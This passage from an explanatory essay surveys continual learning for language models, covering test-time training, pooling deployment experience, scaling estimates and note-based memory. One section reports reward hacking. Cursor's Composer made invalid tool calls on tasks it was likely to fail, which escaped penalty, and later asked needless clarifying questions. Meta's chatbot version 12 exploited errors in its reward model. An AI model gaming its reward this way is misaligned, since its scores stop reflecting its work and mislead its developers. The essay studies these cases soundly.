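Test-time training takes a text that the model is reading and uses it as training data on the spot. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the same goal as ordinary training, which is to predict the next token. Their model reads 1,000 or so tokens, checks its predictions, and takes one step to improve them:

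Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over batch i)

W is the set of weights that can change, i counts the batches, and η is the step size. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of these blocks also has a second, frozen feed-forward layer to protect older knowledge. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model has to use its weights to store information from earlier tokens.

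"End-to-end" refers to how the researchers prepare the model. Ordinary training optimises the weights to predict well as they are, whereas this method runs the updates during training and optimises the starting weights to predict well after them. In a small demonstration with attention removed, updating a model without this preparation helped only slightly, while the prepared model did almost as well as one with full attention.

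That result counts against the overhang argument, because developers did not train today's models to absorb updates well, so switching updates on might do little for them. Tandon and colleagues think an existing Transformer could be prepared for updates afterwards, but they left this to future work. They trained their own models from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights and on up to 164 billion tokens. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the largest predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and read its input 2.7 times as fast. However, training was 3.4 times slower at the short lengths that make up most of a training run. The model also lost details, finding a password hidden in 128,000 tokens of text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention.

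#### Attempts on larger models

A few months later, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and Peking University applied test-time training to existing models in *In-Place Test-Time Training*. They let one part of the models' feed-forward layers change during use, in steps of 512 to 1,024 tokens, without adding new layers. They also trained the models further so that they could use the changes.

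They first converted a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, using about 35 billion tokens of extra training, then repeated the conversion on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. For comparison, they gave an unconverted copy of each model the same extra training. The conversion modestly improved scores on a test of long texts. At 64,000 tokens, the smallest model scored 78.7% with the conversion and 74.3% without it, while the largest scored 70.6% with it and 67.9% without. At short lengths, the two versions scored about the same.

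The conversions have reached models almost twenty times the size of the largest original Titans model. *Select-TTT* (2026), from October, builds on the same drop-in design. But the weights in Feng and colleagues' models return to their original values at the end of each document, so the models start the next one without anything they learned from the last. At the largest scale, the researchers have improved how existing models use a long text, but not their ability to retain what they learn from it.

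### One comparison, four kinds of change

These methods are hard to compare from their own papers, since each paper uses different models and tests. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight methods on the same tests, using the same Qwen3 model of 8 billion weights for all but one. The results depended heavily on what the model had to adapt to.

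Self-distillation is fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards the answers its previous version would have given. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model try the same question several times and reinforces the better attempts. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights.

| What changes | The test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
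| The subject | Using tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts | Monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO learned some changed facts without damaging the rest | With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
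| A noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years | GRPO got worse on both past and future years |
| The agent's surroundings | Chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail | A file of advice and fine-tuning both helped | Success fell close to zero on chains of ten tasks |

The results in the first three rows reflect how each method updates the model. Self-distillation keeps the model close to what it learned earlier, which helps when that is still true and hurts when a fact has changed. GRPO reinforces whichever answers score well. The score was reliable on Wikipedia, but a share price can rise after a bad report, and GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer. In-Place Test-Time Training's results barely changed in any of these three tests, as expected of a method that resets after each input.

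The Gmail test comes closest to an agent at work, because each task depends on what the agent did in the previous one. Fine-tuning raised the success rate on three-task chains from zero to 40%. However, the training examples came from a stronger model that had already succeeded, so this is closer to being taught by an expert than to learning from experience. The advice file raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of the same length, without changing its weights.

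These results are evidence against the idea that one simple addition would let a model learn any job. A job involves all four kinds of change at once, and a developer who combined several methods would still need a way to tell the kinds of change apart. For example, when a customer contradicts the model, the cause might be a changed fact, a personal preference or the customer's mistake. The researchers warn against treating their results as a ranking, since larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, might behave differently.

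### Why separate weights are expensive to serve

Even with a method that worked perfectly, developers would have to choose between updating one set of weights for everyone and updating separate weights for each user. Tandon and colleagues contrast a person's brain, which learns from one life, with a chatbot that its developer retrains every hour on the latest news. The chatbot changes over time, but at any moment it is the same for every user. Learning Patel's writing preferences calls for updates specific to one user, which make serving costs a problem.

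To produce one token, a chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. This is slow compared with the arithmetic, so companies process many users' requests together in a batch, and one reading of the weights serves all of them. For example, a chip that can read 3.2 trillion bytes a second takes five milliseconds to read a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. If 100 users share the weights, each can get up to 200 tokens a second.

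If each of 100 users has a different set of weights, the chip has to read all 100 sets to give each user one token. That takes half a second, so each user gets two tokens a second. The weights would also fill 1.6 terabytes, about twenty times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. Real systems have other overheads that shrink the difference between separate and shared weights, but it remains very large.

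Changing fewer weights avoids most of the memory and time needed to run a separate copy of the model for each user. With LoRA, the server can run the shared weights once for the whole batch and then apply each user's small addition. If each addition were 1% of the model's size, 100 of them would take up as much memory as the model itself, and a token would take about ten milliseconds, compared with 500 for 100 full copies. Sparse memory fine-tuning could use even less memory at first, since 500 slots of 1,024 numbers take up about a megabyte, but the total would grow as the user taught the model more. Test-time training falls between these methods and a full copy. In a model of 760 million weights, Tandon and colleagues' method keeps 88 million separate numbers for each conversation.

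The alternative is to train everyone's experience into one shared set of weights. Requests from different users can still be batched, and companies can use ordinary training methods. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already updates a production model this way. Patel's argument for a jump relies on this form of learning, but shared weights are a poor fit for lessons that are true for only one user or that a company wants to keep private.

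### What is known about frontier models

The cost of conversion probably wouldn't stop the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). If it used a thousandth of the computation of the original training, as it did for Llama, converting a model that took three months to train would take about two hours on the same computers. Even ten times that would be a minor expense. So the second condition for a jump, that developers can add a learning method cheaply, looks fairly plausible as far as the engineering goes.

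The difficulty is finding a method worth adding. Researchers have converted models of 8 to 14 billion weights, but those models mostly gained the ability to adapt within one text or one planned sequence. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make lasting changes without conversion, yet they have been available for years and haven't produced a model that learns a job as a person does. Two problems remain, both of which arise in Patel's paragraph: getting enough varied data from a single experience and knowing what in it was right. Test-time training by predicting the next token gives a model plenty of feedback about what a text contains, but very little about whether its own work was good.

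It isn't clear how these methods would behave in much larger models. Larger models might forget less, and a stronger model could write better practice material for itself. But the repair stage after a conversion could be harder, since there would be more abilities to check and restore. Leading developers publish little about their designs, so one of them may have tried this already. Outsiders would also need better tests to judge the result. According to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, existing evaluations don't show whether an updated model has absorbed new information well enough to revise old beliefs and combine the new facts with what it already knew.

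## How far and how fast pooled experience could raise performance

A forty-year career is about 80,000 hours of work. A hundred thousand copies of one model would together work that many hours in 48 minutes. Patel's prediction of a single merged model "learning how to do every single job" rests on this difference in scale.

However, the copies would repeat much of each other's work, and the model would learn little from any of it without feedback on which parts went well. Some companies already pool experience from ordinary use, and robotics researchers have measured how results change with the number of robots.

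### From many records to one model

To pool experience through the weights, a developer repeatedly collects transcripts of the copies' work and trains the model on them. The developer's servers usually can't reach the place where the work happened, such as a customer's private database, so the developer can't rerun a task to see whether another approach would have gone better. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes training on the transcripts alone.

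Next, the developer has to decide what went well. Real work seldom produces a numerical score, and more often produces error messages, complaints or silence. A developer can pay people to judge the records or infer a judgement from what users do. The second option already happens to some extent without anyone planning it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that people post a chatbot's good answers online and discard the bad ones, and later models train on those web pages. The users' choices then act as a reward, which is hard to control and could conflict with safety training.

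The developer then trains the model, usually on a mixture of new and old records to limit forgetting. For example, *Learning While Deploying* (2026) ran this cycle on 16 robots that restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes. It used both old and new records, and while the robots were working it changed only the part of the shared model that produces movements. After training, the developer tests the new version for damage and sends it to every copy. That version then produces the next round of records, which include any new mistakes it makes.

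### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's programming agent runs on a model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on customers' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can receive several new versions in a day.

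Cursor had previously relied on simulated programming tasks. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person using it is much harder to simulate, and training on real sessions avoids that problem. Because the cycle is short, the model also learns from its own current behaviour. Records from an older version would include mistakes the new one no longer makes and leave out the ones it has picked up. Even with fresh records, the signal is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make any progress.

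The company measured the results with A/B tests, which compare versions by giving each to a different group of users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to get better scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first threw out any record that contained an invalid call to one of the agent's tools. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have edited less and less.

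Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are waiting for results, and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is probably true of faults that users notice. But Cursor's own monitoring caught the excess of questions, and a fault that pleases users could last much longer.

Cursor's system shows that a company can turn ordinary use into a new version of a commercial model within hours, so the length of the cycle is not much of an obstacle. But the measured gains are small. If one session in ten had led to a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% reduction would lower the rate from 10% to about 9.7%. It would also be a mistake to credit each five-hour version with gains of this size, because an improvement of 2.28% every five hours would double the number of surviving edits in less than a week, and Cursor reports nothing close to that.

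We can't tell from these results how far pooling could raise performance. Composer had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the easy improvements may have been gone. Cursor didn't compare it with a version given the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks, so it's hard to say how much the real users contributed. All three measures could also have improved because Composer got better at judging when to edit and how long to work, without learning to solve any new problems. The system learns what Cursor's users want on average. Cursor is still exploring how to tailor Composer to one organisation, which is closer to what Patel wants from an employee.

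### Meta's chatbots and a fleet of robots

Meta has run a slower cycle on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions, eight of which Meta released between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025. In week-long tests, seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the chatbots (by up to 8.8%) and how much they used them (by up to 19.4%). These gains are larger than Cursor's, but people can use a chatbot more without it becoming more capable.

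The twelfth version was the exception. Meta trains its chatbots against a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer. On conversations from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which looked like unusually good progress. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%, and after release the chatbot's users used it 2.9% less. The training had exploited errors in the reward model. Meta now tries to keep each new version's win rate over its predecessor, as scored by the reward model, below 65%, which in effect limits how far the model can move in one cycle.

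Nie and colleagues also found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so Meta relied mostly on trained annotators. This is a problem for Patel's argument. Experience grows automatically with the number of copies, but if people have to judge it, the amount useful for training grows only as fast as the company can hire annotators.

The best measurements of how results depend on the number of copies come from robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, trained up to 96 robots that shared one model. The longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, took two or three minutes. Each robot collected experience for the same length of time, so a larger fleet gathered more. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table, but they didn't show the robots what to do at this stage. The model learned by imitating successful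 attempts, with extra practice on the moments that most resembled those just before a failure.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports tests of a model on two robots that had contributed no experience. The model's success rate on phone packing was 79.2% at the start, 86.7% after training with 16 robots, and 98.3% after training with 96. Using six times as many robots cut failures by a factor of eight, from 16 to two in 120 attempts. People operating the same kind of robot by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

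Pooled experience could also lower performance. Training with eight robots left the model worse at phone packing than before. When the researchers used 16 robots but chose successful attempts at random, without matching them to failures, the success rate fell to 64.2%. In an earlier stage of training, which relied on people stepping in to correct the robots, the gains from larger fleets levelled off or reversed on the three hardest tasks, possibly because the operators couldn't keep up.

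Few office jobs are as narrow and as easy to check as packing a phone. But the experiment shows that pooling experience can improve performance sharply when the copies share a task and their results are easy to judge.

### What the millionth copy would add

Patel expects the returns to diminish. In the December 2025 essay, Patel imagined AI consultants at work throughout the economy. The first 1,000 would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and Patel doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. Patel suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. In its simplest form, such a law would be:

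error rate = c × N^(−a)

Here N is the number of copies, c is the error rate with one copy, and a determines how quickly extra copies help. Nobody has measured a for office work. Suppose that it is 0.1 and that a model trained on one copy's experience makes errors 40% of the time. Since 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.5, every thousandfold increase in copies halves the error rate:

| Copies sharing experience | Error rate |
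|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5% |

Going from a thousand copies to a million therefore only halves the errors. How much that helps depends on the work. If an agent has the same small chance of ruining a task each hour, halving that chance roughly doubles the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. METR's measure of that length doubles every five months, so the extra 999,000 copies would equal about five months of ordinary progress. If a were 0.3, they would cut errors eightfold, which would double the task length three times and equal about fifteen months of progress. The phone-packing results correspond to a value of about 1.2 for a between 16 and 96 robots, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on two failures.

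The same formula also applies to time. If total experience is what matters, running a fixed number of copies for longer has the same effect as running more copies. With a = 0.1, the error rate would halve between the first day and about the thousandth, almost three years later. Most of the improvement would come very early, which fits a jump followed by slow progress better than a lasting rise in the rate of progress.

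*Experience Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a small scale. Several copies of a model answered questions on one topic and pooled what they learned in a common store. Accuracy improved most in the early rounds, then levelled off as the store filled. But the copies drew repeatedly on the same questions, so they were bound to run out of new things to learn fairly soon.

Jobs probably differ a lot in how soon this happens. Pooling helps most with situations that are rare but important. If a problem comes up once in ten million hours of work, a thousand copies running continuously will meet it about every fourteen months, and a million copies will meet it about every ten hours. A person could work a whole career without seeing it. In a job where rare problems determine whether an employer still needs a human, the millionth copy could still add useful experience. Consulting may not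 be such a job, but research might be, since researchers constantly face problems nobody has met before.

### Three thousand lifetimes in one training run

Greenblatt's reply to Patel approaches the question through the cost of computing. Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected AI companies to reach training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives:

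10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If somebody found an algorithm that learned as much from each experience as a capable person does and needed no more computation than a brain, one training run could give a single system thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concluded that this would "basically immediately result in vastly superhuman AIs". This would be a hardware overhang in the original sense, because the computers would already exist and only the learning algorithm would have been missing.

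A guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* helps show what "vastly" might mean. A tenfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, might give three times as many copies of a system, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. A factor of 3,300 is about three and a half tenfold increases, which would improve the rank by a factor of almost 40,000. A system that would have been the 40,000th-best lawyer in the world would become roughly the best, and there would be about 50 times as many copies of it. The guess is speculative, and applying it to lifetimes of learning makes it more so.

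Greenblatt did not expect this to happen soon. The inference holds only if a method learns from as little data as a human and uses as little computation, and a method could easily do the first without the second. If an AI system needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain to learn from the same experience, a run of 10²⁷ operations would cover about three lifetimes, or a third of one if it needed ten thousand times as much. Greenblatt thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before they match the best human learners, and will reach a high level by using far more data and computation than people do. The estimate of the brain's computation could also be wrong by a large factor in either direction, because nobody knows how many operations its activity amounts to.

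Such a system would also need varied experience, as well as computation. At thirty years each, 3,300 lifetimes of learning contain about 100,000 years of experience. A million copies could collect that many years in a little over five weeks, but if they all did similar office work, their experience would be less varied than 3,300 different lifetimes. So even if learning took as little computation as Greenblatt's calculation supposes, the diminishing returns in Patel's power law could still apply.

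### Why models need so much data

How close AI is to human sample efficiency is disputed. Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 100,000 to a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed enormous amounts of practice.

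The usual objection is that these comparisons are unfair, because a teenager comes to the first driving lesson with sixteen years' experience of how objects and other people move, whereas a new network starts with none. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much such knowledge matters. They disguised the things that players normally recognise in a simple video game, such as ladders, keys and monsters. Players finished the original game in less than two minutes, but when the researchers hid the main visual cues together, equally intelligent players needed more than twenty because much of what they already knew no longer helped.

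Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, which may supply at least as much information as a frontier model's training text. Patel replies that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this information and are just as intelligent. Evolution could not have supplied the equivalent of a trained model either, since the human genome takes up about three gigabytes and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. It may instead have supplied good goals and learning rules, which could be hard to copy.

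Size could explain part of the gap. The brain has 100 trillion or more connections, perhaps 10 to 20 times the number of weights in the largest models, and larger networks learn more from the same data. Patel argues that this effect is too weak, using the "Chinchilla" scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's error at predicting text, N is now the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. An infinitely large model would make the middle term zero. When a computing budget is split efficiently between model size and data, that term is about 0.8 times as large as the last one, so removing it would let the last term grow to 1.8 times its size without raising the total error. With β at 0.28, the infinitely large model would need 1.8^(1/0.28), or roughly eight, times less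 data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still far smaller than the gap in data between models and people, a factor of thousands or millions. He infers that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

Commenters on Patel's essay pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next word, so it is odd to use prediction error to compare how efficiently the two learn. They also pointed out that a small drop in prediction error can produce a large change in what a model can do, including how quickly it picks up new tasks. We therefore can't tell from a formula for prediction error how much data a very large model would need to learn a job.

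Patel's best evidence concerns learning after basic training. AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. However, a current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. The size of the gap between human and AI learning therefore depends partly on whether one measures the model's learning in its context window or in its weights.

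Some systems have already closed much of the gap in limited settings. EfficientZero V2, which learns Atari games from scratch, beats the human reference score on average after the equivalent of two hours of play. It builds an internal model of each game and uses it to simulate moves. It does very well at some games and very badly at others, beating the human score in only 15 of 26. Like other systems that simulate moves and replay past experience, it learns more from each hour of play but does far more computation per hour.

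If most of the remaining gap closes in this way, Greenblatt's 3,300 lifetimes could shrink to a handful, and sample efficiency would improve gradually as developers chose to pay for it. If Patel is right about a different curve, someone might find a new algorithm that closed most of the gap at once, which would make a jump more plausible, though perhaps not soon. The Atari results and the speed of learning in context seem to favour gradual improvement, but neither shows a system learning a whole job from a few months' experience.

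Pooling might also make up for poor sample efficiency. Patel accepts that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently if it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A reader of his December essay argued that even if a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies pooling their experience could learn it in a tenth of the time a person takes. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

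### Slow feedback, private records and conflicting lessons

More copies provide more attempts in each round of learning, but they don't make the results arrive sooner, and wars are an extreme case of this problem. Cursor's users usually respond within an hour, so a five-hour cycle is possible, which allows about 1,750 cycles a year. If a business strategy takes a year to test, a million copies will produce a million results after one year, but strategies that build on those results won't be tested until the second. Jackson and colleagues expect to receive feedback less often as agents take on longer tasks, although each response should be more informative because the user will be judging finished work.

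A developer could reward an early sign of success, such as a client's opinion of the strategy, instead of waiting for the final result. That speeds up the cycle, but the model can exploit an early sign more easily than the final result, as happened with version 12 of Meta's chatbot.

For many jobs, records of the work don't yet exist. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the internet contains a vast amount of computer code but mostly commentary about other kinds of work. People publish advice on raising money from investors, for example, but not every step of the negotiations. Without relevant records, even a very efficient learner has nothing to learn from. Reed also argues that developers can't simulate the missing experience, because it depends on how customers and competitors react, which they often don't know themselves until they face the choice. To collect it,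 AI companies would have to put their systems to work throughout the economy and persuade customers to share what happened.

This supports Patel's view that experience on the job matters, but it weakens the case for an overhang, which requires an existing stock of experience. Programming has one, since Cursor and its competitors handle trillions of tokens of real work. If Reed is right about most other jobs, the stock there would start to build up only after companies had deployed capable agents and recorded their work, and the gains would come only as fast as that deployment.

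Customers may also refuse to share their data. Meta filters out information that could identify people before it trains on conversations, which is feasible for a chatbot that plays characters. It is much harder to remove everything confidential from a law firm's case or a manufacturer's plans and still keep what a model could learn from them. This is a problem for Patel's argument, because the workplace knowledge that AI systems lack is what a company has most reason to protect, and much of it would be useless elsewhere.

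A company could pool experience among its own agents instead. Patel notes that a new AI worker could immediately have the skills of all the others at the same firm. If a is 0.1, a private pool of 200 copies would cut the error rate by about 41%, compared with 75% for a shared pool of a million. A private pool would therefore give more than half of the benefit without sending anything to a competitor. But the gains would be spread across many separate models, and no single system would learn every job.

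Some lessons also contradict each other. Patel might cut every rhetorical question from a draft while another editor adds them. A model trained on both sets of corrections could learn to use a moderate number, which would satisfy neither editor. It can learn both preferences only if the records show whose draft it was working on. Developers have to decide how much each source should count. Meta, for example, caps each character at 3% of the conversations it selects, so that the most popular characters don't determine how the others talk.

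Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do most of the learning at work, each with the knowledge its job requires. The developer would periodically train a central model on what they had learned. The two editors' agents could then keep their different habits. But a person or another model would still have to decide which of an agent's lessons were true in general and which only in one office.

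## How much notes, long contexts and frequent releases already provide

Two editors with opposite tastes can each have an agent that keeps its own file of notes, so their preferences don't conflict. The lessons stay in the office where they apply, and nobody has to train a model on private records. Some people think that such notes, together with long context windows and a new model every few months, will provide most of what Patel wants from continual learning. If they are right, the overhang is already shrinking, and a method for updating weights would produce a smaller jump in capability when it arrived.

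### How a lesson gets from one session to the next

Today's agents accumulate knowledge mainly through text such as notes, wikis and skill files, according to *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) by Engram, a company that works on memory for AI agents. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a common arrangement with two layers. Short notes go into the context window at the start of every session and might record that a company prefers German, or where its manuals are. Longer documentation stays on disk, where the model can look things up. In the post author's own software projects, each new copy of Claude receives a brief CLAUDE.md file that points to a much larger collection it can search.

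In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a "writer" model turns finished tasks into notes. It reads the record of one attempt at a household chore in a text-based game, marked as a success or a failure. It can record facts or a procedure in numbered steps, and after a failure it looks for the specific actions that made no progress. It can also write no notes if nothing seems worth keeping. The software then adds the notes to an agent's instructions for new chores of the same kind.

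A skill file can contain examples and programs as well as advice. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), each skill consists of a written description, prompts and small programs, and the agent rewrites the skill after reflecting on how a task went. The next agent runs the rewritten skill, so the changes affect its behaviour directly. For Patel's essays, a skill might combine a style note, twenty paragraphs each shown before and after his corrections, and a program that checks new drafts.

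Writing a useful note is hard because the model has to work out which of its knowledge came from this session and which was already in its weights, then guess how a fresh copy will read the note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes the many irrelevant memories that ChatGPT stored when its memory feature was new to this difficulty. Reading notes takes skill too. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations, while Claude ignored it.

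In *AutoMem* (2026), an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack could only add to its map file. It recorded the same observations repeatedly, never built on them, and died within a few hundred steps. The researchers then trained a model specifically to manage the memory files, and it learned to search them more often before adding anything.

### Training a model to write for its successors

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model as soon as it finishes a task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes waiting. The model first writes notes and documentation, and then a fresh copy receives them and attempts another task, perhaps followed by further copies in a chain. A simple version of the reward would be:

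reward = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − λL

Here s₁ is the score on the first task, s₂ to sₙ are the scores of the later copies, L is the length of the notes, and λ sets the penalty for length. This training would happen before release and would make the model better at both writing and reading notes. Its weights could stay fixed afterwards.

If the later tasks were all identical to the first, the model could just write down the solution. If they were all similar, it might learn to rely on its notes even when they didn't apply. The post suggests, as a "random stab", drawing 89% of later tasks from the same kind of work, 10% from something quite different, and making 1% exact repeats. The length penalty could produce notes too dense for people to read.

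The scheme was a sketch, but others have since tried parts of it. *AutoMem* trained a model to maintain notes, while Engram trained models to use notes that a separate agent had written. Engram's training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained model kept an advantage after edits amounting to 23 million tokens. It had apparently learned how to use notes in general, not just what these particular notes contained. But Engram trained each model on tasks from the workspace where it would be used, so this training was also a one-time weight update.

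### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* also estimates how long a model could go on adding to its notes. Suppose that the context window holds a million tokens and that one task needs 500,000 of them. The other 500,000 are free for notes. If each task adds 1,000 tokens and the model does ten tasks a day, the notes grow by 10,000 tokens a day:

500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days

The author supposes that by then the developer will have released a new model, which will inherit the files, rewrite them more compactly and carry on for about another 50 days. The author made up these numbers to show how much room there is, and considers 10,000 tokens a day very high. That is about 6,000 words, and few people memorise that much new information every day. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

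The post was right about the size of the context window. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, accepts up to a million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. But the gaps between releases have been longer than 50 days. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, three months after Fable 5 (Zeeb 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. At 10,000 tokens a day, a model would write 690,000 tokens of notes in 69 days and run out of space almost three weeks before the next release.

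At 5,000 tokens a day the notes would fit, but inheriting them would get harder. The first model would leave 345,000 tokens of notes. Its successor would need another 345,000 for its own, leaving 155,000 for the old ones, so it would have to cut them by more than half. The next model would inherit a full 500,000 tokens and have to cut them by more than two thirds, as would every model after it. By the fifth model, notes from the first week would have been summarised four times. A larger window would help, and so would moving more of the detail to disk, which the post predicts will happen.

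Notes also cost money every time the model reads them, and Song (2026) points out in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* that this cost grows with the length of the context. At the price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens, reading 500,000 tokens of notes once for each of ten tasks a day would cost $40 a day. That is a lot for a chatbot subscription but not much compared with a professional's salary. An agent that takes many steps would cost more, although developers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed.

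New releases can also pick up lessons through ordinary training. A commenter on the post, who runs the website Gwern.net, publishes as much documentation as possible so that later models will train on it. But the delay is long. In early 2026, a recent Claude model's knowledge still stopped at May 2025. A company also can't do this with confidential records.

Frequent releases don't replace notes, however. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines that Anthropic trains a new model every month on successful programming sessions. Each release would be better at programming but would lack information about the progress of a particular project, which notes can supply. Releases improve general skills and notes supply local facts, but neither provides the skills specific to one workplace that some jobs need.

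### Lambert: a system that looks the same from outside

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in 2025 that continual learning doesn't matter for the path AI is on. Lambert thinks Patel wants language models to resemble people too closely, and points out that aircraft makers developed the airliner without building a bird. He expects that language models won't learn as people do, but that systems built around them will adapt so well that nobody can tell the difference. He thinks this requires only more context and more computing power, which AI companies are buying anyway.

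Lambert blames Patel's disappointing results on how little information the models had. Hardly anyone has collected everything relevant to their job in a form that a model can read. A model estimated that all the articles in Lambert's newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in existing context windows, but Lambert had never tried giving them all to a model. A system that read every article and its performance figures before each task could probably make useful suggestions. Lambert expected better handling of context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

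A jump in economic value looked most likely in jobs like Patel's editing. But if models can get one person's preferences from large collections of past work, the value will arrive gradually, as people connect their files to the models and the models get better at reading them. Lambert makes a smaller claim about the hardest work, such as new biological research, which he thinks will need abilities that developers have to train into the models.

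### What people can't write down

A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that some skills can't be conveyed through notes. A model can learn the rules of chess from its context window, but not how to play like a grandmaster. The same would apply to becoming fluent in a theory that a research project is still developing.

The post's author answered that Claude can already learn an invented game from its rules and a few examples, and play it to some extent. If Claude wrote down its mistakes and why it made them, a fresh copy would start out better, and this could be repeated. The commenter replied that the right comparison is the best human players, given a similar amount of practice, and that larger models did not seem on track to match them through in-context learning. The commenter thought current models use a long context mostly to look things up, using skills they already have.

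An agent could get around this example by writing a chess program, much as Mowshowitz's forgetful pupils could program a robot to play the saxophone. This approach works when software can test each attempt, but it is less promising for skills such as an editor's sense of when a paragraph drags.

Notes also tend to record a decision without the reason for it, which is how Claude Code came to undo Patel's improvements. Lingenfelter (2026), in *The Continuity Map*, describes the same problem in a long inquiry spread over many conversations. A new conversation that started from fragments of the old ones could produce something plausible that missed what Lingenfelter had settled, or treat a provisional idea as established. Lingenfelter's remedy was a dated handoff document recording the state of the inquiry. This helps, but the writer still has to guess which reasons will matter later.

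A wrong guess can be worse than no notes. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same procedure for writing lessons could produce a file that helped or one that left the agent as much as 69.6 points below its score with no file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), coding agents generally followed the instructions in a project's context file and ran more tests, but they did not complete significantly more tasks. *Skill Issue* (2026) suggests that automatically written files mostly repeat the project's existing documentation. Agents can evidently carry text from one session to another, but they are much less reliable at choosing which text to carry.

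### Byrnes: ideas that build on one another

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that notes have a more basic limit. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and has to answer hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

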